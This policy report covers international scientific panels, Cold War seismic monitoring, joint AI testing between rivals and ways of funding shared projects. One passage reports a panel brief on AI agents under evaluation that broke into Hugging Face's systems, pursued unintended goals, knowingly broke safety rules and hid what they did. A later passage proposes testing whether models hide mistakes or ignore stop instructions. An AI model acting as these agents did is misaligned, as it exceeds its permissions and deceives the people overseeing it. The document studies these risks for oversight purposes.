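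The two sides agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Excluding everyone from industry would make it harder for the panel to learn about the most advanced systems, because much of that knowledge is inside the companies.

The resolution also left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules. This vagueness might let the AI panel encourage joint research informally, for example by discussing its list of open questions with national research funders. But a government that disliked the resulting project could complain that the panel had exceeded its mandate, and the resolution would offer the panel little protection.

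#### The first report and the brief on the OpenAI incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy and human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

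The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then published a brief on 21 September 2026 about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that nobody intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found lapses in basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

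The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company could spread across borders.

The brief came out about two months after the incident. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and the scientists in the biological draft would report once a year. The drawback of this speed is that the panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

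The panel also depends on others to gather evidence. It can assess their investigations of an incident, but its mandate does not allow it to run its own.

The brief leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. More reviews of published papers are unlikely to answer this, but several countries could test the same safeguards on a series of increasingly capable agents and look for the point at which the safeguards fail. The panel could propose these tests, but a government or an AI safety institute would have to start them.

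#### A criticism of the panel's definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the panel's first report. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system partly by its "human-defined objectives". Later definitions dropped that phrase, and the panel's version describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this definition will overlook developers' responsibility, and that warnings about extremely powerful AI help advertise AI companies' products.

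The criticism of the wording is reasonable, but it does not apply equally to all of the panel's work. Salvaggio acknowledges that the same report names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The September brief also lists training methods and poor cybersecurity as causes, and both are human choices. A warning can be useful to a company as advertising and still be correct. The definition would matter more if the panel began to propose projects, because it could shift money towards tests of AI systems and away from studies of how companies decide to release them.

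### The Oxford design

Before the UN General Assembly settled on the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a compromise between independence and government control. The Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, normally including the leading AI countries. The Secretary-General would propose 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry, and the council would approve them. The experts would write the annual report and oversee four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

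Each working group would have 15 to 20 experts, and up to three of them could have ties to industry. Separate councils for companies and civil society would advise the experts. The working groups could publish preliminary reports on urgent topics before the council had seen them, so that a slow council could not hold back an early warning.

The proposal's most useful idea is its voting rule. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the annual report, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority. If all 40 states voted, a change would need 27 votes, so any 14 states could block it. At the IPCC, by contrast, one government can delay a sentence in the summary.

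The council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states could block it. A simple remedy would be to publish the experts' version automatically if the council failed to approve it within a month or two.

Morse and colleagues designed the panel to write reports and gave it no part in starting joint research, but their structure could be adapted for projects fairly easily. The experts would write a plan, and the council would need a two-thirds majority to change or reject it. That would give scientists more influence than they have under the biological draft, in which governments write the proposals and all the parties must accept the final list. This arrangement would suit small projects best, since a country outside the council would have little reason to pay for an expensive one.

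### What each body would need to start a project

| Body | Legal basis | Members | Money | Output | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers to the nuclear ban treaty | Decision of the parties, 2022 | 15 experts | No research budget | Papers for the parties' meetings | A wider mandate and funds from the parties |
| UN panel on nuclear war | Resolution 79/238, 2024 | 21 experts | Relies on the UN | A report in 2027 | A new resolution |
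| Biological science mechanism (draft) | A review or special conference must adopt it | One expert per party, and a committee of 25 | Assessed contributions for meetings | Annual reports | Adoption, and a new power to propose projects |
| Biological cooperation mechanism (draft) | A review or special conference must adopt it | Steering Group of 20 states | Voluntary fund for projects | Annual list of projects | Adoption and enough donations |
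| UN panel on AI | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | 40 experts | Staff support from UN bodies | Annual reports and briefs | A new resolution |

The two UN panels would formally be the easiest to change, because the General Assembly could let them propose or organise projects by passing a new resolution. If the Assembly had to pay for the work, the UN Charter would require a two-thirds majority of the states voting. The votes on the nuclear panel and on the members of the AI panel both easily exceeded that. But a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a government to open its laboratories, and some of the countries that matter most opposed these panels or abstained.

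The parties to the nuclear ban treaty could widen their advisers' mandate without amending the treaty. Perera gives 27 November 2028 as the start of the parties' next meeting, but a third of them can call an extraordinary one sooner. AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons would be a particularly suitable subject for the advisers. The review conference raised concerns about it, and neither UN panel covers it properly, because the AI panel has to leave out military uses and the nuclear panel studies what happens after a war begins.

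The biological mechanisms are the hardest to adopt because they need consensus among all the parties. If they are adopted, one more sentence in the rules could let the Reporting Committee send the Steering Group its own costed proposal. Governments would still decide whether to fund it. The convention already requires parties to cooperate, where they are able to, "individually or together", on using biology to prevent disease. Twelve willing governments could therefore start comparing their virus tests now, without waiting for a panel to ask them.

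## Joint scientific projects between rival states

A comparison of virus tests would be more useful if it included states that distrust each other, since they are the most likely to dispute each other's results. But they are also the most likely to fear that joint work will expose a secret or strengthen a rival. Some rivals have worked together anyway. During the Cold War, seismologists from both sides designed and tested a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. In the 1990s, Western governments paid Russian weapons scientists to do civilian research. Joint work on AI has begun, but so far mostly among friendly governments.

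### The Group of Scientific Experts

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and sensitive instruments can record the vibrations thousands of kilometres away. A ban on all nuclear tests therefore depended partly on whether seismologists could detect cheating.

Scientists from rival states first tried to agree on how to monitor a nuclear test ban at a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1958, and it went badly. Britain proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, which nobody built. Even with these posts, some events would have looked suspicious enough to need an inspection. The Soviet Union estimated 20 a year and the United States 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history of the later Group of Scientific Experts by an Italian member. The lower figure suited the Soviet Union, which did not want foreign inspectors. Barth's *Science and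 Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how scientists in these early talks split along national lines over instruments, theories and how to handle data.

After another inconclusive meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a result. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments chose its members. The United States, West Germany and India attended the first session, and the Soviet Union, East Germany and Pakistan joined soon after. China was taking part by 1986.

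The group's task was to specify a monitoring system, and it had a design by 1978. More than 50 stations around the world would record vibrations and quickly send the data over an international network to international centres for analysis.

The design limited what each state had to share. Stations would routinely report only basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and frequency. They would send the full recording, called a waveform, only on request, for events of special interest. Each government also chose which of its stations to offer. The group worked by consensus but made an exception for some appendices that contained national findings, so a country could put its own technical view on record without persuading the others.

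#### The three global tests

The group ran many small trials and three large ones:

| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Length | 2 months | 42 days | About 5 years |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |
| Data | Summaries | Summaries and waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and others on request |

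Only 27 countries signed up for the 1984 test at first, and ten more expressed interest after the group appealed for wider participation. The stations mostly recorded natural earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about a weapon. The data travelled over the network that weather services use. Most reports arrived within a day, but the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) lists many mundane faults. Some countries still typed messages by hand or fed them in on punched tape, and all three data centres struggled with wrongly coded messages.

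More seriously, in the 1991 test only about 40% of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four centres, which were supposed to turn the incoming data into one list. More than half of the roughly 65,000 signals that stations sent in could not be matched to any event. Around half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the system picked up many quarry blasts there and had poor coverage of Africa and South America. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) recorded that the group had not yet studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although this was what governments most needed to know.

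After 1991 the group replaced the competing centres with a single one and split the network into about 50 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 100 or more auxiliary stations, which would send data on request. It tested this system from January 1995. The group's scientific secretary reported in *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) that finding enough countries to take part took much longer than expected, and that many joined only after another government offered money or technical help. Experts who knew the system well but did not run it evaluated the results.

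#### From the tests to the treaty

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. By the time governments adopted it, 32 of the primary and 38 of the auxiliary stations were already running in the third test by the Conference on Disarmament's group of scientific experts, according to *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The test continued until early 2000, while a permanent centre in Vienna took over its software and some of its staff.

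The treaty's full system also detects sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive material. It recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) reports that 337 facilities were planned, of which 303 were certified by late 2021. The treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

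Ringdal and his co-authors took part in this work, so they have a reason to rate it highly, but the station counts support their claim that the negotiators relied heavily on it. The group saved the negotiators years of technical work at a time when governments were briefly willing to agree, but it did not bring about the treaty, which became possible when the Cold War ended.

The group is probably the closest precedent for a panel-led cooperation project. Its experts proposed the tests, wrote the instructions and appointed a coordinator for each of the first two tests. Each government decided whether to join and paid for its own stations and staff.

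### Why the experts could start before a treaty existed

Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 until it finished in 1996. Dahlman (2013) explains in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that nobody treated the group's work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. A government that opposed a test ban could therefore send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding anything. It even had a reason to take part, because a state that stayed out would have no say in a system that might later monitor it.

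The experts also designed a system to collect and analyse data, and left governments the most political question, whether to accuse one another. The treaty kept this division, so its member states decide for themselves whether an event was a violation. Seismology helped too, because better earthquake records are useful even without a ban.

A formal link to the disarmament conference helped governments justify new stations and computers. The Geneva meetings took four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on the system in their own countries. The group had two chairmen in 20 years, although such posts normally rotate.

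A private agreement between scientists can start quickly, but it cannot secure access that a government refuses. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with Soviet scientists that each side could monitor the other's nuclear tests from nearby. Americans installed instruments in the Soviet Union, which no official agreement had allowed before. But when Soviet seismologists prepared to visit the United States to help choose monitoring sites, US officials barred them from the sites because they did not represent their government, according to the Associated Press' *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort* (1986).

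The official group also faced political disputes. In March 1986 some delegations argued that its future work should depend on progress towards a treaty, while others replied that this was outside the experts' responsibilities. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) simply recorded both positions, and the group proposed dates for its next session.

The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of tests while the group met, and could point to its unfinished technical work whenever somebody asked for a ban. Any expert group without a deadline could provide this kind of excuse. However, most of those tests would probably have taken place anyway, since the main obstacle to a ban was that the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing.

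### The International Science and Technology Center

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists were paid very little or months late. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992, the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Canada, Norway and South Korea later helped fund it, and several other former Soviet states joined as recipients.

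A typical project went through these steps:

1. Scientists at a former Soviet institute wrote a proposal for civilian research, with a budget and a list of the people who had worked on weapons. They often had a foreign collaborator.
2. Their own government checked the proposal for state secrets and gave its consent.
3. The center's staff sent it to the funding parties, whose experts judged its scientific quality and looked for possible military uses. A scientific committee also advised on the center's priorities and projects.
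4. The governing board approved projects by consensus, and each funding party chose the ones it would pay for.
5. The center paid the scientists directly, free of tax, and checked their reports, time sheets and equipment.

Direct payment mattered because many institutes were short of cash and might have used the money for something else. Projects also had more than one possible funder, so if the United States was not interested in a proposal, Japan or the EU might still pay for it. From the late 1990s, companies and government agencies could fund projects through the center too.

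The funders received the research results and learned a good deal about who worked at formerly closed institutes. Russia kept its weapons work secret and controlled visits to sensitive sites. This arrangement required far more openness than the seismic tests because foreigners could audit projects inside the laboratories.

By the early 2010s the center had supported roughly 2,700 projects worth more than $800 million, with over 70,000 participants. This averages about $300,000 per project and a little over $11,000 per participant, including equipment, over nearly two decades. So for most participants, the center's funding supplemented a regular job rather than replacing it.

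The best evidence of the effect of Western grants comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may have caused the difference, but scientists who already preferred Western partners may also have been more likely to apply. Survey answers are also a weak guide to how people would respond to a real offer. Many grant recipients still worked part-time at weapons institutes, and the funders could not know what they did when they were not working on the grant projects.

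Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center. By then its economy had recovered and its government no longer wanted to look like a recipient of aid. Its security services had long disliked the access the center gave foreigners, and its parliament had never ratified the agreement, which had operated provisionally from the start. The center closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan, where it continues with other members.

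The center lasted as long as both sides thought they were gaining from it. It suited a period when one side needed money and the other wanted reassurance, so it is a weaker model for two strong rivals such as the United States and China.

### Joint testing of AI systems

In AI, the nearest equivalent to the seismic tests comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, its members gave it a new name that emphasizes measurement and evaluation. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

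In the network's first exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, ability to work in several languages and tendency to invent facts not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method changed the scores, so two institutes could disagree about a model even when both had tested it honestly, much as the seismic data centres disagreed in 1991.

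A second exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. In that exercise, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people still had to check the automatic grading. A third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The institutes examined whether the agents would leak private information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

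These exercises mostly used models that anyone can download, which kept the commercial risk low. They are good evidence that institutes can agree on a common test and find out why their scores differ. They provide little evidence about cooperation between rivals, because most of the members are allies or close partners.

#### Research priorities that rivals could share

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, involved both American and Chinese researchers. It came out of a conference in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 11 countries. They sorted safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

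The *Consensus* also argues that companies and countries can share some safety research without losing much of an advantage. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about aviation safety. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a safer airliner does not usually make a country's armed forces stronger. The *Consensus* has no budget, and its contributors did not commit their governments to anything.

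Ben Bucknall and colleagues looked more closely at what rivals could share in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered four ways in which joint research could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable in general, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

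The paper then assesses four kinds of work against these risks: ways of verifying that others keep an agreement, common protocols and good practice, shared infrastructure, and evaluations of models. It finds verification and common protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Evaluations can be much riskier. For example, a test of whether a model could help somebody build a chemical or nuclear weapon may contain information that governments keep secret.

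Bucknall and colleagues ranked broad areas of research, so their ranking does not show whether a particular project is safe. In evaluation, for example, testing a model on Swahili carries almost none of the risks of testing it on nerve agents. Verification research can also be sensitive if it requires access to a rival's data centres. The four risks are therefore more useful for checking individual projects than for accepting or rejecting a whole field.

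### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The difference in wording is probably harmless here, but a joint project would need one agreed definition of the systems it covers.

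The incident channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious problem with one of its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that these gaps remained in the middle of that month and that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

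*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a plan for an alert channel between the two governments. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers it an advantage that the governments do not have to trust each other first, only accept that both are vulnerable. But earlier hotlines between them have not always worked. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The article adds that the plan does not involve private companies, which would often be the first to know about an incident.

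The part most relevant to joint research is a planned exchange of good practice on evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Officials could do this by describing their methods to each other, without running any tests together. The exchange could still help them prepare for a shared test, because each side would learn how the other measures danger.

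Both governments have strong reasons to be careful. Earlier in September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. While the dispute continues, American officials are unlikely to approve any project that gives Chinese researchers special access to a leading model. China has objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up.

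### A test for choosing projects

The seismic tests, the Moscow center and the AI studies suggest that a project between rivals should benefit every participant, leak few military or commercial secrets, and let each side check the results for itself.

A simple calculation connects these conditions. Suppose that a sound result is worth V to a state, and that q is the chance that the result is sound. The rival gains W, and the state counts a fraction r of that gain as its own loss. There is also a chance p of a leak that would cost the state L. The state should join if:

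qV − rW − pL > 0

A joint project might be worth $20 million to each of two rival states, where each counts half of the other's gain as a loss and a leak would cost it $1 billion. If the result is certain to be sound, each state gains 20 − 10 = $10 million before accounting for leaks, so it should join only if the risk of a leak is below 1%. If the rival would gain $40 million instead, the state's net gain is zero, and even a project with no risk of leaks is unattractive. The net gain is also zero if the project is worth $20 million to each but the state sees only a 50% chance that the result is sound, because this halves its own expected gain but not the loss it counts from the rival's gain.

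Each rival makes this calculation with its own figures, and both results have to be positive. No government can measure these quantities precisely, and a state that strongly fears its rival may set r close to 1. The formula still shows which part of a project to change. Equal access to the results brings V and W closer together, withholding sensitive data lowers p, and independent checks raise q.

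The seismic tests did well on all three conditions. Participants received the same event lists and could compare them with their own stations' records. After the Cold War, researchers made an unusually good check by comparing the American and Soviet lists of tests with recordings from a large seismic station in Norway. The United States had paid for the station, partly to watch Soviet tests. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the station had recorded every test on both lists.

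Checking is harder when the object being tested is secret. British and Norwegian researchers studied this problem in the dismantling of nuclear warheads. They worked on information barriers, devices that measure a secret object but display only a simple answer, such as whether the object matches a declared type. Both sides must be able to inspect the device, or the warhead's owner could rig it to give the desired answer.

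#### Three projects

In the first AI project, American and Chinese institutes would run the same safety tests on the same openly available model. They might measure how often it hides a mistake or ignores an instruction to stop, then find out why their scores differ. Because the model is public, neither side would have to reveal much, and outsiders could repeat the work.

The second AI project would test whether each side's unreleased models can help a user make a biological weapon. The answer matters to everyone, but the test questions could help someone make such a weapon, and the scores would reveal how advanced each model is. A company could also submit a weakened version of its model, and the other side might never notice.

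In the hypothetical biological project, twelve states, including rivals, compare virus tests. The project is physically safe because the samples are non-infectious, but an attacker could use a published list of the engineered samples that laboratories missed to learn how to avoid detection. The project should therefore publish error rates and tightly restrict access to the genetic details of missed samples.

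If State A prepared every sample in the virus project, it could tell its own laboratory the answers. Instead, each of the twelve states could prepare 5 of the 60 samples used each year, and the organisers could leave those 5 out of that state's score. Every laboratory would still have 55 scored results a year, or 165 over three years.

| Project | Value to all | Leakage | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
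| Same safety tests on a public AI model | Moderate | Low | Easy to repeat | Start now |
| Weapons-related tests of unreleased AI models | High | High | Hard, because a company could submit a weaker model | Exchange general methods only |
| Comparison of virus tests | High | Moderate, mostly from details of missed samples | Good if all states supply samples | Start with limits on publication |

#### Where the test fails

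The three conditions favour easy projects over important ones. A public AI model is easy to test, but the greatest danger may come from a more capable model that no outsider can examine. Seismologists had a similar problem and spent years exchanging data before they took up the harder job of telling explosions from earthquakes. A panel could reduce this bias by looking for a safer version of each important project before rejecting the project.

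Leakage is also hard to predict. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make the models follow human intentions. The method later helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. A committee reviewing the early research for commercial secrets might have seen nothing to worry about.

The Moscow center would probably have failed the test, because its funders could not check what the scientists did outside their projects. Yet the center may well have been worth its cost, since even a small reduction in the spread of weapons skills is valuable. States may reasonably accept a project with poor checks when doing nothing carries a high risk.

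The calculation treats each state as a single decision-maker. But a ministry may want a joint AI test while the company that owns the model refuses, or a security service may block a visit that the foreign ministry has approved. The organisers would need the consent of whoever controls the laboratory, data or model, and should get it before asking governments to sign.

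## Who pays

States benefit from a joint project even if they don't pay for it, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. How much this matters depends on the project. A rich state might finance an asteroid mission alone out of self-interest, but it cannot protect itself from foreign outbreaks just by improving its own laboratories.

### Three kinds of public good

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, and that does not run out as more people use it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases, in which the amount depends only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). If x is what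 each state contributes and X is what all of them enjoy, the three kinds are:

| Kind | What everyone gets | Example | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = sum of all x | Cutting emissions | All the large emitters |
| Weakest link | X = smallest x | Disease surveillance | Richer states, for those with the weakest systems |
| Single best effort | X = largest x | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable state or a small group |

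A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Suppose each of ten identical states can spend $1 million on emission cuts, and every $1 million spent is worth $0.3 million to each state. If all ten pay, each gets $3 million of benefit for its $1 million. But a state gets back only $0.3 million from its own spending, so it does better by stopping while the others continue. If all ten do this, nobody pays and each misses a net gain of $2 million. Projects of this kind need binding shares, or some other way to make the large contributors pay.

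Disease surveillance is close to a weakest-link good. If nine countries can detect a new virus within a week and the tenth needs two months, an outbreak in the tenth may reach the others before anybody notices. Extra spending in the nine would reduce this risk only a little.

A state has little reason to free ride on a weakest-link good if it can afford to take part. Suppose each level of surveillance costs a state $1 million and is worth $2 million to it, but only if every other state reaches the same level. The state gains by matching the lowest of the others and would waste money by going further. The main obstacles are therefore poverty and doubt about what the others will do. Richer states can protect their own people by paying for laboratories in poorer ones, but they have not always been generous. The campaign that eradicated smallpox between 1967 and 1979 cost about $300 million,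 of which foreign donors paid only about a third and the countries that still had the disease paid the rest.

Asteroid deflection depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everybody. If a mission costs $1 billion and the largest state expects it to prevent $5 billion of losses at home, that state should pay even if nobody helps. If instead five states each expect to avoid $0.6 billion of losses, none would pay for the mission alone, although together they would avoid $3 billion of losses, so they have to share the cost. They may also want to share control, since a mission that partly fails could move the point of impact from one country to another.

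Experiments broadly support this theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute in turn under each of the three rules. Free riding was lowest in the weakest-link games and highest in the best-shot games. High free riding is less worrying for asteroid deflection because the world does not need a mission from each of some 190 states, but there is a danger that every state able to launch one will wait for another to do it.

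Weakest-link projects have a different problem when nobody knows how much contribution is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did more harm under the weakest-link rule than when contributions were added together, because the others could not make up for one low contribution. A scientific panel could help at almost no cost by publishing a minimum standard, such as the number of days in which a country should be able to identify an unknown virus.

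One project can provide more than one kind of good. In the hypothetical comparison of virus tests, the published method is a best-effort good, since one reliable method can serve the whole world. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker could release a virus where no laboratory has the equipment. It would therefore make sense for twelve well-equipped states to pay to develop the method, and for a common fund to pay for equipment elsewhere.

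### Assessed contributions

On paper, the most dependable way to finance a project is to require every member to pay a share. EMEP, the European programme that monitors air pollutants such as sulphur as they drift across borders, adopted this method after relying in the early 1980s on UNEP and voluntary payments from governments. Those two sources together had been inadequate, according to the treaty text on InforMEA, a UN treaty portal, and UNEP's support was due to stop at the end of 1984.

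In September 1984, governments signed a protocol under which every party in the monitored area owes a yearly share of EMEP's budget. UNECE, the UN commission that runs the programme, calculated the shares using the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income (UNECE 2008). The money covers only the international centres that coordinate the work and analyse the data. In the 2000s the centres cost roughly $2 million a year, so a country with a 5% share owed about $100,000. Parties may also contribute in kind, for example by hosting a centre.

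The protocol protects its members from having to pay the whole bill. It could take effect only after at least 19 states and organisations in the area had joined, with combined shares of the UN scale above 40%. A party cannot leave during its first five years, and it owes its share until its withdrawal takes effect. The drawback was delay. According to Verdragenbank's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, the protocol took effect on 28 January 1988, three years after UNEP's money was due to end. Governments could have avoided this gap by putting the funding rule in the original convention.

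The Aarhus Convention, which covers public access to environmental information and is also served by UNECE, has no such rule. In 2025 its parties were still discussing whether payments should be mandatory, recommended or voluntary (UNECE 2025). In a July 2026 letter, the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, blamed the convention's funding crisis partly on unpredictable, late or missing contributions (EEB 2026). The comparison makes EMEP look slightly better than it should, because governments commit more easily to a small technical programme than to one that helps citizens challenge them.

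#### When the largest payer stops

An assessed share is a legal debt, but there may be no practical way to collect it. In June 2025, countries agreed to raise the UN climate secretariat's core budget by 10%, to €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. The United States would owe 22% of it and China 20%, up from 15% (Abnett 2025, *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*). The United States did not attend the talks that approved the budget, and President Trump's January 2026 order to leave the IPCC also covered the climate convention.

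Payments to the UNFCCC for 2026 were due on 1 January. By the middle of May, 148 parties had not paid in full and €24.3 million of the year's €41.1 million was still missing, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). At the end of June the unpaid total, including debts from earlier years, was €38.1 million. The United States owed €15.4 million of this and China owed €9.7 million (UNFCCC, 2026), which together made up two thirds of the debt.

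Some of this is ordinary lateness. UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 17 October 2025* (2025) put the unpaid part of the 2025 contributions at €10.5 million out of €37.1 million, a much smaller proportion than in the spring of 2026. The two largest payers were also late before Trump returned to office. In October 2024, the United States still owed €7.3 million and China €5.6 million, though both promised to pay that year (The Japan Times, 2024). But an office that pays salaries every month can run out of cash even if every government eventually pays.

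The UN has the same trouble on a larger scale. The Secretary-General described its cash position as fragile, and only 145 of 193 members had fully paid their 2025 dues by the start of December (Global Issues, *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*, 2025). Under the UN Charter, a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as two full years of contributions, so a government can owe slightly less than that for years and keep its vote.

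Private donors filled part of the climate secretariat's funding gap. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, pledged to cover the American share. In the first half of 2026, it gave $12.05 million to the secretariat's fund for additional activities, and the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, gave $6.17 million. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) reports total gifts of $31.5 million for that period, so the two foundations gave 58% of the total. Germany gave the most of any government, $6.67 million.

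These gifts do not cancel the American debt. According to UNFCCC (2026), €6.9 million from a donor outside government would pay for work that the secretariat had planned to finance from its core budget. Core spending will fall by the same amount. The secretariat can carry on, but it depends on a donor with no duty to give again.

#### A $50 million project

The size of the largest share matters even when everybody else is willing to pay. Suppose that a treaty's members divide the cost of a $50 million project on a scale that gives the largest payer 22% and the next largest 20%. They would pay $11 million and $10 million. If the largest payer leaves and the budget stays the same, the remaining members have to cover the full cost with shares that add up to only 78% of it. Each old share has to be divided by 0.78:

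new share = old share ÷ 0.78

Each remaining member's bill rises by about 28%, so the state that owed $10 million now owes $12.8 million for the same project. If that state also leaves, the other members have to divide their original shares by 0.58, and their bills end up 72% higher than at the start.

| Original share | Original bill | After the 22% payer leaves | After the 20% payer also leaves |
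|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $11.0 million | None | None |
| 20% | $10.0 million | $12.8 million | None |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $3.2 million | $4.3 million |
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.64 million | $0.86 million |

Members could instead keep their bills the same and cut the project to $39 million. That might be acceptable for a stockpile, which would hold 22% fewer doses, but not for a spacecraft, which is useless unless it is complete. They could also agree in advance that no bill may rise by more than 10% in a year. They would then raise $42.9 million and need the other $7.1 million from a reserve.

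If a state stays a member but stops paying, the other members' bills do not rise automatically, so the project has $11 million less than it planned to spend. The shortfall often becomes clear after the project has signed contracts. A treaty could reduce the damage by requiring members to pay each year's share before work begins and by requiring a reserve at least as large as the biggest share.

### A fund that states refill

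A fund that covers several years gives projects more certainty than yearly payments. Developed countries refill the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund every three years, in shares based on the UN scale of assessments. The fund helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer or the climate, and after the CFC-11 case it also set money aside for monitoring stations. Since 1991 it has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects are complete.

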